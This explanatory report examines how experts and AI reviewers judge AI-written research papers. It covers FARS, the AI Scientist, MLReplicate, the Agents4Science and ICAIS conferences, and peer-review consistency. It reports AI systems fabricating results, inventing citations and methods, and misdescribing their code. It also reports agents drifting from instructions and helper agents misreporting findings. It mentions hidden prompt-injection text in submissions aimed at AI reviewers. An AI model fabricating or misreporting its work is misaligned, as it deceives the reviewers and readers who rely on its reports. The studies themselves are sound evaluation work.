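Many venues, including ICLR, have already decided that authors should disclose AI use. According to 林, IEEE Access asks authors to name the system in the acknowledgements, identify the sections that contain AI-generated text, images or code, and explain how much they used it. It recommends disclosure, but does not require it, when AI has only polished the language. FARS had included a disclosure statement in the second soliton manuscript, but Skuse deleted it and put his name on the paper. The editor knew about the test, but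 an author who did the same without permission would have broken the journal's rules.

Such rules are hard to enforce. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* on a study by Yi Bu and Yongyuan He, who examined the policies of more than 5,000 journals and estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in over a million papers. More than 3,500 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use. Most papers with signs of AI use didn't disclose it, and such papers were about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one. The method could not reliably distinguish a paper AI had written from one whose authors had used it to correct their English, so the study doesn't show how many fully AI-written papers have been published.

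Disclosing the system's role in the acknowledgements also tells reviewers that the paper is AI-written, which rules out a blind test. Developers who want a blind test need the organisers to keep this information from reviewers, as the ICLR workshop did. A developer who hides the system's role without the organisers' agreement is deceiving the venue.

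## What do experts find when they examine AI-written papers closely?

A few chosen submissions show what a system can produce, but not what it usually produces or whether its findings are sound. In other studies, experts examined more material, such as a system's whole output, its code and logs, or its attempt at a question they had already spent months on. They judged most of the papers too weak for a main conference, usually because the experiments were too limited to support the main claim. In the largest study, reviewers also recorded integrity problems, such as invented methods or results, in more than a quarter of the papers.

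### An early audit

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist using GPT-4o. They chose a subject they knew, recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), and asked for ways to reduce their energy use. The AI Scientist proposed ten ideas, and the researchers added two of their own. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well-known techniques.

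Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors and never led to a paper. The other seven led to papers with a median of five references. Four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions.

Some of the faults were visible only in the code. One of the researchers' own ideas was to save energy during cross-validation by adjusting the number of parts the data is split into. Cross-validation tests a model on each part in turn to estimate how well it will perform. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the new method can save energy but can't improve performance.

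One group of experts compared the AI-written papers they examined to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Their test used a single small dataset and a model that is now obsolete, but reviewers have found many of the same faults in papers from later systems.

### Every paper from one run

The company Analemma built FARS, the system that wrote the second soliton manuscript sent to IEEE Access. In its first public run, FARS produced 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours. Analemma gave it nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, and more than half of the papers went beyond them. Each paper is short and tests one hypothesis, and FARS writes up negative results too. Analemma published all the papers with their code and logs.

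In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 282 expert reviews of 140 of these papers; the other 26 received none. Reviewers used a form based on ICLR's, with possible overall ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and an acceptance threshold of 6. Under instructions adapted to suit the papers, they were not to mark a paper down for being short, and were to count a well-motivated hypothesis as a full contribution even if the experiments refuted it. They also had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw data.

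| Overall rating | Share of reviews | Share of those reviews that recorded an integrity problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | none | – |

The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Nobody gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it that score. Sixteen papers, or 11.4% of those reviewed, averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews. The share of papers that a conference would accept is therefore probably lower than 11.4%, but probably higher than two in 95, because conferences also accept some papers whose reviewers disagree.

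One of the better papers, rated 6, 6 and 4, reports a negative result about attention sorting. This technique reorders the documents in a language model's input by how much attention the model gives each one, usually over several passes. Models also give more attention to certain positions in a text. The paper tested whether correcting for this bias would make a single pass work as well as several, and found that it would not. Reviewers praised it for testing a falsifiable claim and presenting clear evidence.

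Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, including all 50 that gave a score of 6. Nearly half said that a paper had used too few datasets or covered too narrow a field, and nearly half doubted that its results would hold in other settings. Almost a third wanted tests showing how much each component of the method contributed. Tang and colleagues attribute some of these complaints to the short format but acknowledge that some papers lacked enough evidence for even one small claim. They used a language model to sort the comments into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

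Reviewers rated the papers' writing higher than their research. On scales from 1 to 4, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, and no reviewer gave a 4 for contribution. Contribution scores also correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.743, compared with 0.451 for presentation).

### Checking the papers against their logs

The integrity audit separated deception from slips and ordinary weaknesses. It counted reporting a number that contradicts the logs as a violation, but not garbling an author's name in a reference to a real paper or testing a method on too few datasets.

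Reviewers recorded violations in 47 reviews, which covered 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). In 124 reviews, they described at least one of the audit's eight types of fault, whether or not they considered it a violation.

| Type of fault | Example | Reviews that described it | How many of those recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | Leaving out unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different figures for the same result in the abstract and a table | 37 | 19 |
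| Language and reasoning | Vague generalisations, or confident statements that are wrong | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or comparisons | Describing one model when the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | Numbers that appear nowhere in the logs | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | A reference to a paper that does not exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | A proof that relies on an unstated assumption | 7 | 3 |
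| False novelty | Presenting an established result as new | 5 | 1 |

A review that described two types of fault appears in two rows, so the last column adds up to 98 even though only 47 reviews recorded a violation.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the audit reliably catches the most serious faults, but the table shows only that reviewers who noticed an invented method nearly always treated it as a violation. It doesn't show how many such faults nobody noticed. Measuring that would require papers with deliberately planted errors. One paper was rated 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its code and data. The other two either missed the problem or considered it minor.

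False claims of novelty were probably much more common than the five mentions suggest. Code and logs can reveal a wrong number, but not whether someone has already published the method. When Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for earlier sources, they found borrowed methods far more often, though in other systems' work.

The link between low ratings and integrity problems is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues see it as evidence that violations are concentrated in the system's weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds a fabricated result will lower the rating, so the same pattern would appear even if violations were spread evenly across weak and strong papers. Reviewers who checked the code less carefully may also have missed problems and given higher ratings as a result.

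Analemma had a stake in the outcome. It recruited the reviewers and wrote the review standard, and two of the reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, also co-wrote the FARS paper. Reviewers also picked papers on topics that interested them. All of this would tend to raise the ratings, which makes the low average more convincing. But reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and were told not to assume good faith, which may have made them harsher. Some short papers by people would also fail a check against their code and logs, but the reviewers examined no human papers for comparison, so the study can't show how many.

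### When reviewers judge the manuscript alone

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated research systems on the same eight tasks, each taken from a paper that ICML named as outstanding in 2025. The researchers summarised each paper's hypotheses, experiments and findings, then adapted the summary to the type of input each system accepts.

Of the 48 attempts, 45 produced a manuscript. Eight manuscripts had fewer than three pages and were rejected without review. AI reviewers judged the other 37 and accepted ten. Only those ten went to human experts, who knew that AI systems had written the papers and wrote three reviews of each. Most of the experts were active researchers who had reviewed for major conferences.

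The experts were much less impressed than the AI reviewers. For most systems, their average rating fell between "reject" and "borderline reject". Agent Laboratory, which wrote five of the ten papers, averaged 3.2 out of 6, although one reviewer gave one of its papers a strong accept. The only paper from a system called AI Researcher received a strong reject from every reviewer. It had placeholders instead of the names of its dataset and measures, and it described a component that was missing from the implementation.

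Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. In their abstract, Gaddipati and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the papers the AI reviewers accepted. But 59% of ten papers is not a whole number, so the figure must refer to reviews.

The results for CycleResearcher suggest that reviewers can miss fabrication when they see only the manuscript. CycleResearcher writes text but doesn't run experiments, so any experimental result it reports as its own must be invented. Yet experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems whose work they saw. The rate for Agent Laboratory, which does run code, was 59%. CycleResearcher writes more fluently than the others, and reviewers seem to have noticed its fabrication mainly when the text contained signs of it, such as contradictory claims about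 speed. However, each system received few reviews, and two of the eight original papers were position papers, so a paper on the same subject might not need experiments.

CycleResearcher was also the cheapest system, at $0.46 a paper, and experts rated its work above that of AI Researcher, the most expensive at $17.72. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than its cost. However, the comparison includes only one AI Researcher paper, and CycleResearcher is cheap partly because it skips the experiments.

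Human experts saw only the papers that AI reviewers had accepted, so the study can't show whether any of the other 27 deserved acceptance. The systems also ran mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models had surpassed by 2026.

### Grading by people who have worked on the same question

Reviewers who have the code can check what a system did, but may not know what it should have tried instead. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders had already spent months on the same question. Co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the method, according to the team's summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

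The researchers used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt. They then graded the results on a NeurIPS review form.

One question, called Personas in the study, was whether a language model's personality can be separated into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given, so the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

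Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, using general-purpose agent software called OpenClaw. They had 120 hours, then a 24-hour extension because they still rated their own papers below the acceptance threshold. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a clearer rewrite because the submitted drafts were very hard to follow.

| Score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
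| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, thought the agent had no good reason for choosing its five main traits, which included formal, cheerful and cautious. He also questioned how it measured them. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many typical words the model used. A model could score well just by picking up vocabulary. In a fair comparison, changing the model's weights worked no better than an existing method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

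Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to its central claim. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen accepted the observations, because he knew from his own research that those signals don't work, but he called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought this alarm matched one of two published methods, but he couldn't tell which because the main text and the appendix described different tests.

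The graders also praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa noted the unexpected finding that a model can learn the style of a harmful model without behaving harmfully. The agents also handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and dealing with crashing machines. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

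Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. Helper agents invented or misreported something in five cases, and the main agent caught all five. The papers failed mainly because of the agents' research decisions, so checking the numbers against the logs would not have exposed the most serious problems.

### Where the projects went wrong

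Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the logs: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and drifting from instructions.

The problems began while the agents were still choosing an approach. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration, but it settled on the first method after five hours because a quick test looked promising. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, largely because of small tests on artificially altered data. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so rejecting ideas after weak tests left it with the least interesting one.

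Neither agent returned to the ideas it had dropped, although the TabPFN agent had more than 100 hours left. Both had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Africa observed that the hypotheses became less interesting each time the agent discarded one.

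The agents also spent less than half of their $3,000 budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. They ignored the minimum time for exploration and the page limit. NeurIPS allows nine pages and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Some of these failures may come partly from the design of the study. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative result. The software bug also wiped some of each agent's working memory, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. But the Personas run had similar problems despite losing memory less often. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their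 early conclusions.

To check whether the model or the software was responsible, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem: it spent most of its $3,000 on trying out hypotheses and, after just over two days, had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It improved on the earlier work by finding and using a dataset in which the changes to the data were real, not artificial. But its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no new contribution in the paper. They don't report a score from Nguyen for it. The rerun makes it less likely that one model or software package caused the failures, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

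### How much can two papers show?

The graders were not blind, and at least one of them compared the agent's paper with his own. In a side note that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A grader with that attitude might have marked down an agent that took a good but different approach. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can check them.

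However, many of the graders' objections don't depend on their opinions of AI. Anyone can confirm that a paper is too long or that its appendix contradicts its main text. Other objections required expertise that an ordinary reviewer might lack, such as recognising an older method or knowing which signals had already failed. A blind reviewer with a few hours might have seen a careful negative result and scored it higher. For these two papers, the graders' knowledge probably affected the scores more than the lack of blinding did, especially since both were well below the threshold.

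The small sample is a bigger limitation. By the same calculation as for Sakana's three papers, two failures out of two are consistent with a true success rate as high as 84%. The study therefore shows in detail how these agents failed but gives very little evidence of how often such agents fail. Both questions were also broad, and an agent might do better with a small extension of existing work.

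The results may also soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan further evaluations with more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Kirgis and colleagues note that Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to the natural sciences in *Real Science Is Harder than Benchmarks*. Experts compared AI-written papers with published originals by other researchers. These experts had no answer of their own to defend, but they may also have known the question less well. Another risk of using published work is that the original paper may have been in the AI system's training data, or that the system may be able to find it online.

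### Matching the method to the fault

The studies found different faults largely because their judges saw different things.

| Fault | What reveals it | Study that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments crash before there is a paper | Records of failed runs | Beel and colleagues |
| Most finished papers are weak | Reviews of most of a system's output | Tang and colleagues |
| The paper describes something the code didn't do | Code and logs | Tang and colleagues |
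| One system does worse than another | The same tasks for every system | Gaddipati and colleagues |
| The agent gave up on an idea too soon | Logs of the whole project, read by people who know the question | Kirgis and colleagues |

Combining all of these in one study would be hard, because grading papers as closely as in the shadow evaluations takes too long to repeat for 140 papers. The FARS reviewers could cover that many, but most had not worked on the exact questions the papers addressed. Broad studies give better estimates of how often a fault occurs, but close grading is better for finding out why a project went wrong.

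*Into the Unknown* (2026) combines some of these strengths in a set of 15 open problems. For each one, an agent receives a published paper with its code and data, along with a direction for further research. The paper's author proposes the direction and decides in advance what a successful follow-up must achieve. The agent then submits a new paper with its code and logs. One set of criteria covers the author's conditions for success, and another covers integrity, including whether every number in the paper can be traced to an entry in the logs.

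Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder for graders to mark down a result just because they would have approached the question differently. But it could penalise an agent that finds something valuable the author didn't anticipate.

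## What happened at conferences with AI authors and AI reviewers?

Human experts can't spend days on every AI-written paper, so at a few new conferences AI reviewers read all the submissions, and human experts either see only the most promising ones or make the final decision. The first was Agents4Science, which Stanford University and the company Together AI held online in October 2025. It accepted 48 of 315 papers and published the rejected ones too. This makes its record unusually open, but the record doesn't show how the papers compare with ordinary research.

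### An AI as first author

Almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI as an author. The organisers of Agents4Science argued that this encourages researchers to hide how much AI contributed, so they made AI authorship compulsory. The AI had to do the work of a sole first author, including writing the code, making the figures and drafting the text. People could suggest ideas, check the output and give feedback. The conference took papers from any field but excluded those that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by people. Authors could not reply to reviews.

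Authors also filled in two checklists. One covered methods and ethics and followed the NeurIPS version. The other asked who had done the work at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, authors chose one of four categories:

- **A:** at least 95% human
- **B:** 50–95% human
- **C:** 50–95% AI
- **D:** at least 95% AI

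In practice, the authorship rule allowed a lot of human work. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that only 56.7% of submissions had a self-reported C or D at every stage. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most came from researchers directing general-purpose models, usually OpenAI's, so the conference was only partly a test of automated research systems.

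### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

The organisers rejected 62 incomplete submissions without review. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines. Each of the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions.

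AI and machine learning made up 64.3% of the complete submissions and 69.6% of the accepted papers. Mathematics had 15 submissions and physics had 10. Others came from biology, medicine, astronomy and economics.

Because no human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, it isn't clear how many good ones the AI reviewers turned away.

### How the AI reviewers scored

To prepare the AI reviewers, the organisers gave them anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, which already had human scores and decisions. They then repeatedly revised the instructions to make the AI scores correlate more closely with the human ones. All three models received the same final instructions but gave very different scores.

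| AI reviewer | Average score (1 to 6) | Average difference from the human expert, on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The way the AI reviewers were prepared may explain why these differences remained. Adding two points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so choosing instructions by correlation doesn't correct a reviewer that is too generous. The ICLR papers were also mostly or entirely the work of people, and instructions that suit those papers may not suit AI-written ones.

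Gemini's high scores helped papers reach the human experts. A paper with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the other two reviewers averaged 4.0. In Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers*, a collection of experts' comments, the computer scientist David Powers recalled that Gemini gave the vast majority of papers a 6. That can't be true across all submissions, because Gemini's average score was 4.23, which means at most about 65% of its scores were 6, but it may be true of the top 79.

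The human experts seem to have been much less impressed. If Gemini's score was nearly always higher than the expert's, an average difference of 2.73 means the experts averaged no more than about 3.3. The same papers had needed a 4.0 from the AI reviewers to reach the experts. GPT-5's and Claude's scores were closer to the experts', but the average difference doesn't show whether they ranked the papers in the same order as the experts. The AI reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another.

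The written reviews also varied in quality. Gemini called one paper on human-like text generation "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while its human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable results. But on another submission, an AI reviewer and a human both objected that the study covered only two overlapping transport lines under simplified conditions.

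### False references and other errors

The organisers built a program that searched the web for every reference and flagged any it could not find. It flagged nothing in 111 submissions, about 44% of the total, and at least one reference in each of the other 56%. Some flagged references may be real but hard to find online, so the share of submissions with invented references is probably lower than 56%. Powers noted that in papers with fewer references, the program tended to verify a smaller proportion of them.

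AI reviewers caught several other mistakes. One submission gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. In another, all three AI reviewers found that the abstract didn't match the rest of the paper, which also made conflicting claims about which gene best predicted patients' outcomes. These examples were chosen by Bianchi and colleagues, so they don't show how many errors the AI reviewers missed.

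A separate program searched for hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. It found them in two papers, and the conference accepted neither. *BadScientist*, one of the three papers that won top awards at Agents4Science, investigates whether an AI can write unsound papers that fool AI reviewers.

Several authors complained about invented references, faulty code and exaggerated conclusions. Others found the models uncreative, and one wrote that the AI struggled to propose complex experiments "beyond the templates it had been given".

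### Did human help improve a paper's chances?

People were most involved at the start of a project. Powers reported that AI received at least 95% of the credit for the hypothesis in fewer than a third of submissions, compared with over half for the writing.

Papers with a D at all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which works out to acceptance rates of about 12% for these fully AI-driven papers and 21% for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human help. The evidence is weak, because with so few accepted papers, a gap that wide would occur by chance more than one time in ten. When papers with a C at some stages are included, the group's share is nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

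The categories are also the authors' own estimates, and nobody checked them. Even if the difference is real, the human help may not have caused it, because researchers who put more time into a project may also have chosen better questions.

### A prize-winning paper on job markets

*Simulating Two-Sided Job Marketplaces with AI Agents* won one of the three top awards. Silvia Terragni and her co-authors built a simulated job market that uses language models to make decisions instead of the fixed rules of older simulations. They used it to study how differences between the models affect the market's efficiency and fairness. They reported that AI did most of the work at every stage.

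The human reviewer, an economics professor, called Terragni's paper "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area" and found the results "well supported". Powers heard her present it and thought it deserved the award regardless of how much AI had contributed. He said the AI systems had sped up the project and supplied economic knowledge that her team of computer scientists lacked. But the team had trouble keeping the systems focused and adapting the code they wrote.

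This is the strongest praise from a specialist for any paper Bianchi and colleagues describe. It comes from one reviewer, and the organisers chose which remarks to publish.

### A rejected automated system

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome of submitting papers written by an automated research system. The system imitates a new student whose supervisor has given it one published paper and its code. It lists the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement and edits the code until the results beat those in the original paper. It then tests which parts of the new method matter and writes a paper.

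The team submitted extensions of three published papers. Two concerned recognising images that belong to none of the categories a model knows, and the third concerned detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. The conference rejected them. Its AI reviewers found the work technically sound and clearly presented, but raised four main objections:

- The improvements over the original methods were small.
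- The ideas were only moderately new.
- The papers compared each method with the original but not with other rivals.
- They gave little theoretical reason why the changes should work.

Miyai and colleagues accepted all four criticisms. They thought more original ideas and fairer comparisons would need human help. The last criticism is about a weakness in the system's design. The current version can try up to 50 rounds of changes and stops when one beats the original, but it has no step for working out why the change helped. Miyai and colleagues concede that some of its successes may be luck and might not carry over to other data.

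They add that rejection doesn't necessarily mean their system is weak, because most of the accepted papers had human help. The organisers' figures support this, since authors reported at least 95% AI work at every stage for only about seven accepted papers. If those reports are accurate, a paper could still get in without much human help.

The team later had a different AI reviewer score papers from a newer version of the system. Some scored higher than the paper the team had picked as best on the same topic, but when the researchers read these papers, they found more invented numbers and unsupported claims.

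### ICAIS 2025

A month after Agents4Science, the International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS) took place in Beijing from 23 to 25 November. Its organisers included researchers from the University of Chicago, Tsinghua University and Westlake University, according to UChicago CS's *UChicago researchers help launch first international conference on AI scientists in Beijing*.

ICAIS had separate tracks for AI and human work. Three AI reviewers scored each submission, and a human expert made the final decision, so experts had a say on every paper. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AiraXiv*, who built the conference's submission platform, report these results:

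| Track | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 82 | 26 | 31.7% |
| Human-written | 32 | 16 | 50.0% |
| Total | 114 | 42 | 36.8% |

The gap between the tracks suggests that the AI papers were weaker, but with so few papers, chance alone would produce such a gap a little less than one time in ten. The human papers were also a small group that authors chose to submit to a new conference about AI scientists, so they may not represent ordinary research. The AI track accepted papers with a substantial AI contribution as well as fully AI-generated ones.

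Accepted papers generally had higher AI scores than rejected ones. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher AI score 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this agreement could have arisen because the AI scores influenced the experts, if they saw the scores before deciding. The Agents4Science experts could not see them beforehand. In the study by Gaddipati and colleagues, the same AI reviewers accepted papers that human experts then rated poorly.

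AI reviewing saved time. Authors received a full set of AI reviews in 10.3 hours on average, and the conference cycle took a month and a half, compared with about nine months for a traditional conference. Authors revised about a fifth of the submissions during that time, and the new versions generally received higher AI scores. Pan and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign that the papers improved, but they could also mean that authors learned to satisfy the AI reviewers.

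### A successor in 2026

The research group Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani announced an online Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc) for July 2026, modelled on Agents4Science. CAISc's *Call For Papers* has a looser authorship rule than Agents4Science, requiring either that an AI be the main author or that AI gave substantial support to a significant part of the work. Authors must list where people intervened as well as what the AI did.

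The biggest change is a separate track for problems whose solutions a program can check, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible space. The program compares each answer with the best known result, and a person then reviews the solution. Other papers go to a panel of AI reviewers and then to human experts. This could leave experts more time for work that needs judgment, although they still give the final review on both tracks.

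### What can such a venue show?

The main advantage of these conferences is that authors have a reason to be open about using AI. Disclosure might get a paper rejected at an ordinary venue, but Agents4Science required it. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists accepted and rejected papers with their scores from AI and human reviewers, the authors' estimates of AI involvement, and the results of an automated code check. Outsiders can count the failures among these submissions, but not the papers that authors generated and never submitted.

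The conference results can't show whether the accepted papers would have succeeded elsewhere. Agents4Science had no human-led papers for comparison, and its 19% acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality when the quality of the submissions is unknown.

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) matched 247 Agents4Science submissions and 143 FARS papers with human-written papers of the same type on similar problems. Software checked each paper for six signs of disconnected reasoning, such as figures that no other section mentions, or tables of results without any concrete examples. A score combining the six signs identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs.

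However, leading venues had accepted all the human papers, while Agents4Science had rejected most of the AI ones. Oh and colleagues found that their measures also separate accepted from rejected ICLR papers better than chance, so part of the gap probably reflects selection rather than AI authorship. The measures test how well the parts of a paper connect, not whether its findings are true.

The Agents4Science organisers described the conference as a low-risk place to learn from both discoveries and "instructive failures". Afterwards, Bianchi and colleagues recommended that journals adopt a similar checklist of AI involvement. They concluded that AI reviewers can catch some technical errors and could help authors before submission or assist human reviewers.

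Some critics objected to the whole idea of the conference. Raffaele Ciriello, who studies information systems at the University of Sydney, told Scimex that it was at worst "an unfunny parody of what science is meant to be", because research depends on human interpretation and debate. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, argued that an author must be able to consent and to answer for the work, which an AI can't do.

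Karin Verspoor of RMIT University argued that AI models are least reliable at the edge of existing knowledge, where new research takes place. Before the conference, the AI ethics researcher Armin Chitizadeh worried that AI reviewers would undervalue unusual work. After attending, he said the AI reviewers had often overlooked a paper's core ideas and focused on superficial points. He still welcomed the conference's openness and wanted more events like it.

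## How reliable are expert judgments of research quality?

Agents4Science judged its AI reviewers by how closely their scores matched those of human experts, and most studies of AI-generated research also treat expert opinion as the standard. Its value as a standard depends partly on inter-reviewer agreement, which is how closely independent reviewers of the same work agree. It also depends on predictive validity, which is how well a judgment made in advance matches what later happens, such as whether a method works. Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes two committees that choose papers by counting their references, and so would make the same decisions for a reason that has nothing to do with quality.

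### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, when the conference received 1,678 submissions. They picked about 10% of these at random and sent each one to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

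By 2021 NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more erratic as the conference grew. That year's chairs repeated the experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They again duplicated a random 10% of submissions without telling the committees. Their analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

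A conference that rejects most papers will produce many matching decisions by luck, so the results need a baseline. If each committee accepted a share *p* of the papers at random, then

expected disagreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If two committees had each accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773).

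| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected by chance | 75% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. The 2021 experiment covered five times as many papers and found nearly the same rate, so the conference's growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions more arbitrary.

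The committees agreed much less on which papers deserved special attention. In 2021, one set of committees recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other set recommended 25, and only three papers were on both lists. These choices also depend on how many people a paper is likely to interest, so they may be more subjective than the decision to accept. Being recommended for a talk or spotlight is weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

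The 2021 figures have two weaknesses. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher average score. This may have made the committees' decisions differ more.

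### Agreement on ideas and on papers

Reviewers seem to agree less about idea proposals than about papers. The ideation study measured agreement on ideas by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. The researchers used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom 25% of ideas, then measured how often the other half agreed about which were good and which were bad. They averaged the results over 20 different splits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time because the top and bottom groups are the same size.

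| Work judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Idea proposals in the ideation study | 56.1% |
| Papers in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment | 66.0% |
| About 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions on language models | 71.9% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The researchers think ideas are harder to judge because there are no results to look at. That is plausible, but their comparison with NeurIPS isn't quite fair. Each idea had two to four reviewers, so each half of the group was only one or two people, while the NeurIPS figure seems to compare the decisions of whole committees. The 2021 committees accepted 49.4% of the papers that their counterparts accepted and rejected 85.1% of those that their counterparts rejected, which averages about 67%. Larger groups agree more because differences between individual opinions partly cancel out.

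The 56.1% figure for ideas is not clearly better than guessing. The top and bottom groups contained only about 65 ideas in total, so chance could easily move the result by six points.

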